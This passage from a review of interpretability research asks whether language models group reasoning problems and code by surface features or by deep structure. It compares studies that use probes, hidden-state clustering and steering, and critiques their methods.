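If a surface feature shifts all the hidden states in a text by about the same amount, subtracting one state from the next removes that shift. In the four-vector example, moving from energy to Newton's second law changes (3, 1) to (3, −1) for the spring and (−3, 1) to (−3, −1) for the ramp. Both changes are (0, −2), so their cosine similarity is 1, while the cosine similarity between the states of the two energy problems is −0.8.

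Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, applied this idea to logical arguments. They had GPT-5 generate 30 abstract deductions of 8 to 16 steps and rewrite each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The table gives shortened versions of three steps from one deduction.

| Logic | Weather | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| If A, then B | If moisture converges over the city, then thunderclouds develop. | If the firm earns three times its interest costs, then it can pay its interest. |
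| A | Moisture is converging over the city. | The firm earns three times its interest costs. |
| Therefore B | Thunderclouds develop. | The firm can pay its interest. |

The models only read these arguments; they didn't have to come up with them. For each step t, the researchers averaged the final-layer hidden states of that step's tokens to get a list y_t. They then calculated the change from the previous step:

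Δy_t = y_t − y_{t−1}

The table below gives the average cosine similarity between arguments that share their logic, topic or language. The shuffled versions contain the same steps in random order.

| Model and measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, states | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, states | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, changes | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
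| Llama 3 8B, changes | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, states, shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, changes, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Zhou and colleagues report that hidden states cluster by topic and language, but their averages show that language matters far more. Sharing a topic makes states only slightly more similar than sharing logic does. For changes in hidden states, sharing logic matters most. The four other models they tested showed much the same pattern.

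The researchers also measured how sharply the path through the hidden states bends at each step, using the circle that passes through three successive states. A smaller circle means a sharper bend. In Qwen3 0.6B, the patterns of bends for two arguments had an average correlation of 0.53 when the arguments shared the same logic, 0.11 when they shared a topic, and 0.13 when they shared a language.

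Zhou and colleagues take these results as evidence that models learn logical structure beyond surface form. The results rule out topic vocabulary as the explanation, because arguments about weather and finance share few of their main words. But arguments with the same logic also have parallel sentences, so a model that registered only sentence forms would also show similar changes from step to step. In both examples, step 1 has the form "if …, then …", step 3 begins with "for any", and later steps cite the same earlier steps by number. The whole dataset has this parallelism, because GPT-5 was instructed to preserve the number of steps, their order and their dependencies.

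The shuffled arguments don't show whether the similarity comes from logic or from sentence form. Shuffling puts a conditional sentence in one argument opposite a plain statement in the other, so it would destroy the similarity in either case. Using four languages makes exact word matching a less plausible explanation, since the English "if" and the German "wenn" are different tokens. But the sentence types and step numbers are the same in every language, so they could still explain the similarity.

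A stronger test would vary the sentence forms while keeping the logic, for example by rewriting the conditional as "Thunderclouds develop whenever moisture converges." It would also include invalid arguments that resemble valid ones, such as "If moisture converges, then thunderclouds develop. Thunderclouds are developing. Therefore, moisture is converging." This argument has the same sequence of sentence types as the valid one in the table, but its conclusion doesn't follow because thunderclouds might have another cause. If the changes reflect logic, they should be less similar between these two weather arguments than between two valid arguments on different topics.

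### What probes can show

Averaged final-layer states, the kind Yang and colleagues used, can contain a good deal of information about individual problems. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 26,860 problems of four kinds: packing bins, colouring graphs, scheduling jobs and filling a knapsack. Each problem came in a standard file format, a code-like format and ordinary language. The researchers tried averaging the final-layer states, taking the largest value in each dimension, and using only the last token's state.

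Some of their probes predicted properties that a problem doesn't state directly, such as the density of a graph, and did so moderately well. One graph has 100 points and 1,902 of 4,950 possible connections, so its density is about 38%. Other probes predicted which algorithm would find the best solution, about as well as models that used hand-designed measurements of the problems.

Which algorithm works best on a problem is close to deep structure, so the result is evidence that a model's averaged states contain more than format. However, the best algorithm can depend on something as simple as the problem's size, which also affects the length of its text. Da Ros and colleagues trained a separate probe for each format, so their results don't show whether the model represents the same graph the same way in a file and in a paragraph.

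A probe's success is hard to interpret if wording and structure always go together. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to identify three types of reasoning: deduction, induction and abduction (finding the best explanation). It reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. But the questions for each type came from a different dataset, and the datasets differed in vocabulary and format. When the researchers removed information about the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to 33.5%, almost exactly chance.

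Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only format. Their warning is sound, but the drop to chance accuracy doesn't prove that conclusion. Each dataset contained only one type of reasoning, so removing everything a linear probe could use to identify the dataset also removed everything it could use to identify the type of reasoning.

The same thing happens in the four-vector example if a researcher has only the spring problem about energy, (3, 1), and the ramp problem about Newton's second law, (−3, −1). Subtracting the average for each object leaves (0, 0) in both cases, which removes the principle along with the object, although the original states contained both. With such a dataset, a researcher can't tell from either the 100% or the 33.5% whether the model represents the type of reasoning.

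Sahoo and colleagues also added the average difference between two types to the model's hidden states while it answered questions. This didn't have a significantly greater effect than adding random directions of the same size, which is some evidence that the difference doesn't determine how the model reasons.

### Stories with the same plot

In *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025), Lee, Song and colleagues set wording against structure more directly. They used 360 questions in which a model must choose the story most analogous to a source story. For instance, a story about missing a train but meeting a friend is analogous to one about getting injured but coming back stronger, because in both something good follows a misfortune. The wrong answer shares many nouns with the source story but isn't analogous to it.

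Lee and colleagues paired each source story with the analogous story and with the distractor. They trained probes on activity at the last token in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to distinguish the two kinds of pair. Accuracy was already above chance (50%) in the early layers and averaged 82.9% across layers 20 to 30. They conclude that the model develops a representation of analogical structure as it processes the stories.

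However, the probe could have succeeded without detecting any analogy. The distractors share many nouns with the source and the analogous stories share few, so a probe could label pairs with few shared nouns as analogous. Lee and colleagues left out the two random stories that the original questions included as wrong answers. Pairs with random stories would have helped separate these explanations, because random stories don't share the source's plot and usually don't share its nouns.

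A second measurement is harder to explain by word overlap. For each token in the source story, the researchers found the token in the other story with the most similar hidden state. They counted a match only if the two tokens were each other's closest, then divided the number of matches by the number of tokens in the shorter story. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs".

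On the questions that Qwen answered correctly, the source had more matches with the analogous story than with the distractor, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. On the questions it got wrong, the distractor had more matches in most layers. Word overlap alone can't explain the matches on the correctly answered questions, because shared nouns should produce more matches with the distractor. The cause of the difference between the two sets of questions is still uncertain, since some analogous stories may have had wording that made them easier both to match and to choose.

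Qwen's answers were also much less reliable than the probe's accuracy might suggest. When each question was asked with the two options in both orders, Qwen chose the analogous story both times on 197 of the 360 questions, or 55%. Random guessing would do so on 25%. Gemma-2-9B-it did so on 61% and Llama-2-13b-chat on 42%.

Lee and colleagues looked for evidence that models use relational information in simpler analogies, such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to …". The relation "author of" doesn't appear in the text, so the model has to infer it. They kept only questions for which the model knew both facts and couldn't give the answer without the first pair. They could decode the relation from the hidden states of the middle and upper layers much more often when the model answered correctly. They could decode facts about the individual items roughly equally often whether the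 answer was right or wrong.

They then tried to correct some of Qwen2.5-14B's errors. Replacing the first pair with one from a question the model had answered correctly fixed 35.6% of them. For the remaining errors, they copied the hidden state of the second item (Jane Austen's place in the example) onto the word "as", which fixed another 30.5%. This suggests that the model sometimes represents the relation without passing it to where it's needed. The 30.5% figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best.

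### When the wording is misleading

*Structured but Silent* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a probe can detect more than wording. It tested probes on requests with deliberately misleading surface cues. The probes used the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to predict what kind of capability a request called for, and had to get three labels right: source, transformation and effect on the world. The comparison methods used only the text, through word counts, counts of short sequences or embeddings from a model called E5.

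| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Short sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

On the 220 misleading requests, the probe's accuracy was over 20 percentage points higher than that of any other method, so the hidden states contained information that those methods didn't extract from the wording. But the probe's accuracy fell by about 34 points, compared with 45 to 50 for the others, so some of what it had learned from ordinary requests evidently depended on surface cues too.

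When the researchers gave Llama four examples and asked it for the labels directly, it got all three right for 68.0% of the ordinary requests, compared with 94.0% for the probe. The probe had been trained on many labelled requests, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a model's first answer can be a poor guide to how much information its hidden states contain.

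## Does working through a problem bring out its structure?

A model that has only read a problem may not yet represent its deep structure, and may work that structure out while writing a solution. Chi and colleagues considered a similar possibility for the physicists they studied and described two ways a solver could arrive at a category.

In one account, solvers identify a problem's category by analyzing the problem. McDermott and Larkin proposed that a solver represents a problem in four stages: its words, then the objects and their positions, then physical concepts such as forces and energies, and finally equations. Experts who sort by the concepts would have to reach a later stage than novices who sort by the objects, which fits the experts' slower sorting. Chi and colleagues preferred another account, in which a few cues suggest the category early on.

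If cues are enough to identify the principle, a language model's hidden states should reflect it by the end of the problem's text, whereas if the category comes from analysis, the hidden states should come to reflect it as the model writes its solution.

### Clustering solutions by activity inside the model

For *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi and colleagues had eight open models solve the same 3,800 problems. The models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The problems came from five collections, ranging from computer-generated exercises to competition mathematics. The researchers then fed each model's solutions back into it and recorded its internal activity on the reasoning tokens, excluding the problem and the final answer.

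They summarized each solution in a "signature" with three numbers for each recorded component of the network. Two of them measure the typical size of the component's output. If h_t is the output at token t, d is the number of entries in it and |R| is the number of reasoning tokens, these are

a = (1/|R|) Σ_t ‖h_t‖₁ / d

r = √[(1/|R|) Σ_t ‖h_t‖₂² / d]

The first averages the entries without their signs. The second averages their squares and takes the root, so large entries count for more. The third number is

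ι = a · ‖∇L‖ / ‖θ‖

Here θ stands for the component's parameters, and L measures how improbable the model's own solution is, per token, under the probabilities the model assigns. The gradient ∇L measures how much small changes in those parameters would change L.

A signature therefore records how active each component is, but not the direction of its output. The first two measures give a = 2 and r ≈ 2.24 for all four hidden states in the spring and ramp example, (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), so they can't be used to distinguish the four problems, even though the states contain both the object and the principle. Signatures can still reflect structure if different methods use different components, but that is a different kind of evidence from similarity between hidden states.

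The researchers used k-means to cluster the signatures separately for each of the 40 combinations of model and collection. The number of clusters was set automatically each time, within a range from five to 12, and the total was 225.

### Do the clusters correspond to approaches?

Goudarzi and colleagues first compared each clustering with 200 random groupings of the same sizes. The clusters had a better silhouette score in every comparison, though their average score was only 0.20. This is an easy test to pass, because k-means, unlike random grouping, is designed to produce tight groups. For example, evenly spaced points on a line score about 0.56 when the line is cut into five equal parts. The test can't distinguish five approaches from five ranges of one continuous quantity, such as solution length.

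The number of clusters also raises doubts. For the 1,200 competition problems in the MATH collection, the program chose five clusters for each of the eight models, the minimum allowed. It might have chosen fewer without that limit, and five is a small number of approaches for competition mathematics.

To find out what the solutions in each cluster had in common, the researchers showed the five nearest its centre to two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The models were told to pass a cluster if at least four of the five solutions shared a specific approach that was narrower than the topic or cut across topics. Claude passed 82.2% of the clusters and GPT-5.4 passed 77.3%. For comparison, the models also judged sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters from the same model and collection. Claude passed 6.2% of these sets and GPT-5.4 passed 11.2%.

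One cluster contained elementary word problems in which the solver calculates several amounts and then combines them. In one, a man buys a cow for $600, feeds it for 40 days at $20 a day, pays $500 for a vaccination and sells it for $2,500. His costs are $1,900, so he makes a profit of $600. Another is about the time it takes to wash stains out of clothes.

One cluster from the MATH collection mixed algebra, geometry, number theory and precalculus. Its label described the method as turning the conditions into equations, eliminating variables and solving, which could describe much of competition mathematics. The label fits some of the examples only loosely, such as a solution that works out how often each digit appears in the numbers from 1 to 10ⁿ.

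The large gap between real clusters and controls is good evidence that solutions near a cluster's centre resemble each other. But the judges saw only the five most central solutions from each cluster, and clusters held 135 on average, so the solutions in a cluster may have seemed more alike than they were. The controls were also easy to reject because they mixed random solutions from several clusters.

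Goudarzi and colleagues also clustered the solutions by their words, and those clusters would have been a harder comparison. In 81.8% of the text clusters, more than 70% of the solutions belonged to one topic, compared with 36.9% of the clusters based on activity inside the model. The researchers conclude that the text is organized by topic and the activity by approach.

However, the judges never rated the text clusters, and a cluster can have both a single topic and a single approach. GSM8K, the collection of elementary word problems, has only one topic label, so all 43 of its activity clusters have a single topic. About 90% of them still passed the judges' test. The text clusters might have passed at a similar rate, in which case the models' internal activity would have no special connection with approach.

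### Asking for a different approach

The researchers also tested whether the cluster changes when a model solves the same problem differently. For 50 problems, they wrote two paraphrases each and a total of 130 prompts asking for particular approaches. They then clustered each model's new solutions and calculated two rates. The shift rate is the share of problems for which the approach prompts produced solutions in at least two clusters. Paraphrase invariance is the share of paraphrases whose solutions stayed in the same cluster as the solution to the original wording.

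These rates aren't on the same scale. A problem counts as shifted if any of its approach prompts differ, so more prompts mean more chances to shift, while each paraphrase counts separately. To compare them, suppose that 20 problems had two approach prompts and 30 had three, which gives the right total. Suppose also that each prompt stays in the original cluster with the same probability p as a paraphrase, independently of the others. Ignoring the small chance that all of them move to the same new cluster, the expected shift rate is

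1 − (0.4p² + 0.6p³)

The last column of the table gives this estimate.

| Model | Paraphrase invariance | Shift rate | Shift rate if approach prompts acted like paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
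| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Goudarzi and colleagues required a shift rate of at least 0.50 and an invariance of at least 0.70, and every model except Mistral-7B met both. By the estimate here, paraphrases alone would also have produced a shift rate above 0.50 in five of the eight models. The approach prompts produced a higher shift rate than that estimate in all eight. The difference is large for Ministral-8B but only 0.07 for the smallest Qwen model, which could easily be chance with 50 problems.

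The experiment shows that different approaches to one problem often land in different clusters, but it doesn't show that the same approach to different problems lands in the same cluster. Solutions "organized by approach" would do both. For the spring and ramp problems, this would be like finding that a force solution and an energy solution differ, without checking whether the two energy solutions belong together.

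### Could the length of a solution explain the clusters?

Asking the model for another approach also changes how much it writes. Checking every case takes more space than a short algebraic argument, and a list of cases uses different kinds of token from a paragraph of prose. Averaging the signature over tokens doesn't make it independent of length.

Research on choosing training data gives a specific reason for concern, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients (*LESS*, 2024). *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that the size of the gradient, averaged over tokens, fell roughly in proportion to 1/log T for a response of T tokens. By that rule, the gradient for a 2,000-token solution would be about 30% smaller than for a 200-token one. Goudarzi and colleagues rescaled all signatures to the same overall size, but this wouldn't remove the effect, because only one of the three numbers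 for each component depends on the gradient.

Clusters based on length would also have little to do with topic, since every topic has short and long solutions. Length probably can't explain all of the judges' results, because five competition solutions of similar length usually won't share a specific method. But Goudarzi and colleagues don't report a test that matched solutions by length, so it's unclear how much of the pattern length explains.

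Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SliceGraph*, used length-matched comparisons and had people judge the solutions. Three open models attempted each of 318 mathematics and science problems 64 times. The researchers cut the solutions into slices of 256 tokens and recorded which of the network's neurons, or individual units, were most active in each slice. They grouped solutions to the same problem into a "family" if the solutions passed through similar slices. In 85.5% of problem-model pairs, the correct solutions formed more than one family.

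Two annotators judged 77 pairs of solutions without knowing which family each solution belonged to. Where they reached a clear judgment, they saw the same strategy in 94.4% of the pairs from the same family, but saw different strategies in only 47.6% of the length-matched pairs from different families. These rates average 71%, compared with the 50% expected if the families were unrelated to strategy. So the families reflect strategy, but they often separate solutions that a person would group together.

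Chen and colleagues attribute this to families capturing finer differences than strategies do. Length may also contribute, since by their measure nearly half of the variance in solution length lay between families. Because they built the families separately for each problem, topic can't explain the result, but the study also can't show whether different problems are grouped together when they share a method.

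### Is the structure there from the start?

These studies summarize whole solutions or large parts of them, so they don't show when a model settles on an approach. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its hidden state at each point in its reasoning.

One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy was no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, and then it rose above 90%. On simpler tasks, the earliest hidden states contained a rough signal about the answer. Xu and colleagues attribute this early signal to pattern matching and conclude that models plan only a short way ahead.

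A rough early guess followed by step-by-step work resembles the account that Chi and colleagues preferred. But recognizing a problem's deep structure is different from finding its final answer. A physicist who reads that a block falls onto a spring may think of energy conservation at once without knowing how far the spring compresses. A model could likewise represent "count the digits" from the first token without representing the result. To test for that, researchers would have to train the probe to predict the method.

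*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) tests whether hidden states from a step-by-step solution can help a model answer without showing its steps. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 84.6% right when it reasoned step by step and 8.7% when it had to answer directly. The researchers copied the hidden state of a single token from the step-by-step solution into the direct run on the same problem. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one such copy led to the right answer.

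That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tried every token of the solution at about half of the model's layers, and one success was enough. Testing 16 layers on a 150-token solution allows 2,400 attempts. The success rate of individual copies is more informative. It fell from 33.6% for tokens in the first quarter of the solution to 22.0% for those in the last quarter.

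If each step added to a representation of the structure, we might expect later states to help more than earlier ones. The copied states may instead have prompted the model to reason step by step after all. The problem was still in the prompt, so the model could have analysed it from scratch. States from verbs succeeded more often than states from the numbers in a calculation (41.8% against 13.2%). States from words also tended to make the model write out its reasoning, while those from mathematical tokens tended to produce short answers. Mehrafarin and colleagues did show that the content of the copied state matters, because random replacements of the same size preserved only 20.7% of the successes.

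### Actions with misleading names

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, at different points in long solutions to puzzles about rearranging four blocks. The disguised versions keep the rules but replace the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words. The table shows three of the 15 main namings, with QwQ's accuracy on each.

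| Action | Mixed words | Gardening | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | attack | plant | prosecute |
| Put down | succumb | harvest | acquit |
| Stack | overcome | nurture | testify |
| Unstack | feast | prune | appeal |
| **Accuracy** | 33% | 5% | 14% |

The names are surface features, and what an action does to the blocks is part of the deep structure. With ordinary names, QwQ solved 96% of the puzzles. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that words from one familiar subject, such as gardening, are especially hard to ignore. This is less certain because, in their additional tests, QwQ did about equally well with cooking terms (27%) and invented words (29%). They left one set of names, made of random strings, out of their analysis because QwQ still recognized the original puzzle.

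Every 200 tokens, the researchers averaged the hidden states at recent mentions of each action. They then subtracted the average over all the actions in the same set of names, to remove what those names share, such as a gardening theme. As the reasoning went on, the resulting vectors for the same action under different names became more similar, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. At layer 40, "attack", "plant" and "prosecute" ended up close together and separate from the words for the other actions.

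Different actions also became less similar, with increasingly negative scores against the averages across namings. This isn't separate evidence, because the vectors for the four actions add up to zero after the subtraction. When matching actions point in more similar directions, different ones must on average point in more opposite directions.

Solving the puzzle doesn't seem necessary for this convergence. Qwen2.5-32B, the base model from which Alibaba trained QwQ, solved none of the disguised puzzles. But when it read QwQ's solutions, its hidden states converged in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. So the long text QwQ writes seems to bring out the similarity, whether a model writes it or reads it. A model can also have these representations without being able to use them well.

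To test whether QwQ uses them, the researchers took vectors for the actions from late in successful solutions and mixed them into the hidden states of new attempts. They did this at mentions of the actions between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, using either vectors from the same naming or averages over all namings. In another test, they subtracted the vectors. The table gives average effects over 14 namings.

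| Change to hidden states | Compared with | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Add vectors from the same naming, layer 20 | No change | +1.6 |
| Add averages over namings, layer 20 | No change | +1.8 |
| Add averages over namings, layer 40 | No change | +1.4 |
| Add random vectors, layer 20 | No change | −0.4 |
| Subtract vectors, layers 10 to 30 | Subtracting other actions' vectors | −2.9 |

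The gains are one or two more puzzles in a hundred. The largest gain for any naming was 11 points, for the mixed words, but the researchers picked the best of four layers for each naming, which exaggerates such figures. All eight combinations of vector type and layer they tested had a positive average effect, but only the three in the table were statistically significant, and none would remain so after a strict correction for the number of tests.

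One control, run in a smaller test, also complicates the interpretation. From layer 30 onwards, giving each action the vector of a different action helped about as much as giving it the right one. In the middle layers, the mismatched vectors did harm, as expected if the model uses these vectors to tell the actions apart. The interventions support a small causal role for the shared representations, but most of QwQ's ability to solve these puzzles remains unexplained.

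### Steps that different problems share

Solutions to unrelated problems can also share individual steps. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps by clustering the hidden states of single tokens in Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. The tasks included competition mathematics and the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). One cluster corresponded to choosing the nearest city, and others to checking and comparing results.

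The researchers then derived a vector from each cluster and added it to Phi-4's hidden states while the model looked for a route. The nearest-city vector raised the share of routes that always go to the nearest city by up to 56%. A vector for checking increased the number of verification words about eightfold. The effects weren't entirely specific, since a vector for calculating distances also tripled the number of verification words. Vectors from the mathematics problems, such as one for planning the final answer, made Phi-4 try more routes.

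This is stronger evidence of a causal role than the clusters of whole solutions, and it shows that some steps don't depend on the subject. But Lippl and colleagues grouped tokens rather than problems. Checking a result is useful in almost any problem, so two problems can share that step and still have different deep structures.

### Why the reading and solving studies are hard to compare

Yang and colleagues' circuit problems clustered by format, while the solutions in Goudarzi and colleagues' study didn't cluster by topic. But the studies differ in much more than whether the model was reading or solving, so these results don't establish that models group problems by surface features when they read them and by structure when they solve them.

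| Study | Model's task | Tokens | Layers | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reading circuit problems | Whole prompt, averaged | Mainly the last | Hidden states |
| Zhou and colleagues | Reading arguments | Each step, averaged | Last | Hidden states and their changes |
| Goudarzi and colleagues | Solving | All reasoning tokens, averaged | All recorded components | Sizes of activity and gradients |
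| Chen and colleagues | Solving | Slices of 256 tokens | Many, combined | Sets of most active neurons |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | Solving | Names of actions | Mainly 40 | Hidden states minus the naming's average |
| Lippl and colleagues | Solving | Single tokens | 17 | Hidden states |

The choice of tokens matters because a solution may name the method outright, as in "by conservation of energy", whereas a prompt is full of the symbols of its format. Hidden states could therefore reflect structure better during the solution simply because the structure is now in the text.

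The result also depends on which layer is studied. In QwQ, the separation between actions became clear only around layers 20 to 30, so a study of layer 10 would have missed it.

The choice of measure can determine whether hidden states appear to cluster by object or by principle. In the spring and ramp example, they cluster by object. Subtracting the average for each object, much as Kharlapenko and colleagues did for each naming, turns the two energy states into (0, 1) and the two Newton states into (0, −1). The states then cluster perfectly by principle, although the model has done no further computation. The subtraction can't explain why similarity grew during QwQ's reasoning, but it can make states at any single point look more structural than they would in Yang and colleagues' analysis.

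A fair comparison would use the same model, layer and measure throughout, on problems whose surface features and deep structure vary independently. Researchers would record the model's hidden states at the end of each problem statement and at fixed points in the solution. They would also have the model read another model's solutions, to separate the effect of working through a problem from that of having a solution in the context.

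## Do code models group code by names, by syntax or by function?

Code makes it easier to vary surface features and deep structure independently. A routine that adds up a list of prices still gives the same total after a programmer renames its variables `x7` and `q`. Names are surface features, and so is most of the syntax, the form a programming language requires, such as the keyword that opens a loop. The deep structure is the code's function, or what it does when it runs.

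### What carries over from the recall experiments

Larger chunks probably helped the experts in McKeithen and colleagues' study remember more of a program than beginners did. A language model, by contrast, can look back at every token in its prompt while it writes, so it can often copy a 31-line program word for word, in order or shuffled, without grouping anything. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2025) therefore measures copying and understanding separately, by testing whether models can reproduce a Python routine exactly and whether they can predict what it returns.

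The order of recall is also less informative for models than for people. A model asked to repeat lines of code will probably follow the order of the prompt, and one told to use any order may sort them on purpose, which makes the task a card sort. Adelson shuffled lines from three programs and mapped which ones people recalled together. Researchers could still give a model those lines and check whether its hidden states are more similar for lines from the same program or for lines of the same syntactic type.

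Some tasks designed for people can be given to models almost unchanged. According to Détienne, Rist asked experts and novices in 1986 to describe programs as groups of lines that "did the same thing", and a model can follow that instruction too. Détienne notes that the lines of one plan are often scattered through a program, so a fair test shouldn't require grouped lines to be adjacent.

A brief literature search turned up no study that gave a language model the human recall task, though one may exist. In the closest experiment found, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the tokens in pieces of code and had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, summarize each piece in one sentence. They scored the summaries from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference description.

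| Code shown to the model | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Original | 18.8 |
| Half of the tokens shuffled | 17.8 |
| All tokens shuffled | 15.0 |
| Original order, names replaced with placeholders such as `var0` | 15.0 |

Destroying the order of the code lowered the score about as much as removing its names. However, a summary scores higher if it mentions the right topic, and a model can still infer the topic from jumbled code that contains the word "palindrome". Shen and colleagues didn't see a comparable pattern on other tasks.

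### Clusters of tokens

In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) fed a collection of programs to three code models and recorded the hidden state of each token. They left out very common tokens such as `int` and `{`, used k-means to divide the rest into 350 clusters at each layer, and labelled the clusters in three ways.

| Label | How the researchers assigned it | Example of a cluster |
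|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The tokens share a piece of spelling | `tab1`, `sum1`, `ans1` |
| Syntactic | At least 90% of the tokens have the same grammatical label from a parser | `public`, `private`, `protected` |
| Semantic | A language model described the tokens' role in the code | `abs`, `max`, `floor`, `pow` |

The next table shows how many late-layer clusters had a shared prefix or syntactic label, before and after additional training. For DeepSeek-Coder, the prefix figure comes from layer 12 and the syntax figure from layer 27.

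| Model and additional training | Shared prefix | Shared syntactic label |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, none | 33% | 94% |
| CodeBERT, labelling syntax | 35% | 97% |
| CodeBERT, detecting compile errors | 37% | 87% |
| CodeBERT, identifying the programming language | 12% | 84% |
| UniXcoder, none | 11% | 27% |
| UniXcoder, labelling syntax | 32% | 98% |
| UniXcoder, detecting compile errors | 34% | 71% |
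| UniXcoder, identifying the programming language | 23% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, none | 26% | 78% |

CodeBERT appears to group tokens by syntax, but syntactic labels don't fully explain its clusters. A cluster can have several labels at once. For example, `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1` are all variable names, and they all end in `1`. The syntactic labels are also broad. CodeBERT's 328 syntactic clusters share only 36 labels, or about nine clusters per label, so something else, possibly spelling or function, must separate clusters with the same label.

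There is no comparable percentage for semantic clusters. The labelling model was told to find a role for every cluster, and it found a clear one for all but 21. A model that is good at finding themes can probably find roles for many clusters that formed for other reasons, so the labels are weak evidence of grouping by function.

Sharma and colleagues found that shared spelling was most common in the lower layers and persisted in the deeper ones. Syntactic agreement was highest in the early and middle layers, then levelled off or fell. They read the fall as a shift towards more abstract concepts, but a cluster that mixes syntactic labels isn't necessarily organized by function.

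They also conclude that training on syntax sharpens syntactic clusters, while training on the other two tasks blurs them slightly. That is true of CodeBERT, but in UniXcoder all three kinds of training made syntactic clusters much more common. For language identification, they write that only two or three CodeBERT clusters lacked a syntactic label, but their results table shows an increase from 22 to 55.

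To test whether the clusters depend on names, the researchers renamed variables, clustered again and matched each old cluster with a new one. For each pair, they divided the number of tokens in both clusters by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.675, which means that two clusters of the same size would share about 81% of their tokens. Shuffling the order of statements lowered the overlap to 0.53.

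The researchers call the clusters robust to superficial changes, but they don't report how much the clusters change when k-means runs twice on the same code. K-means can give different groups from different starting points, so some of the change after renaming may come from k-means rather than from the new names.

Even a perfectly stable cluster of `max` and `floor` would group tokens rather than programs. Two programs that find the largest number in a list could have their tokens in the same clusters or in different ones, depending on how each is written.

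### One algorithm in several languages

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, compared whole routines by averaging the hidden states of their tokens. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on problems with solutions in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. In one experiment they replaced the names in a routine with random strings and checked that it still passed its tests. In another they compared solutions to the same problem in different languages.

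In both tests, the cosine similarity was at or near its highest in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 15 in Llama and 31 to 43 in Qwen. Probes that predicted a token's syntactic type did worst in the same ranges, at layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen. Yin and colleagues call these ranges "concept layers" and conclude that they represent a program's logic independently of its language.

The similarities alone don't establish this, because the comparison lacks pairs of unrelated programs. A second experiment fills this gap by asking whether two pieces of code do the same thing, with both matching and non-matching pairs. Yin and colleagues counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above a threshold. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported matches that are real) with recall (the share of real matches found):

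F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Best layer | F1 from hidden states | F1 when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 0.823 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 38 | about 0.86 | 0.768 |

The best layers fall within the proposed concept layers, which is good evidence that programs with the same function are closer together there than programs with different functions. The advantage over asking the model is less impressive, because always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.667 if half of the pairs match, which makes Llama's 0.684 a very weak baseline. These were also base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Two solutions to the same problem often share details such as input format and constants, so function may not explain all of the similarity.

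The models also keep programming languages partly separate. When Yin and colleagues switched off 315 neurons in Llama that were especially important for Go, its success rate at writing Go fell from 34.8% to 4.3%, while its rate for Python fell only from 46.3% to 44.5%. Python and JavaScript were less separate in Llama, where switching off the Python neurons cut the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%. Doing the same in Qwen hardly affected JavaScript.

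### What a variable does

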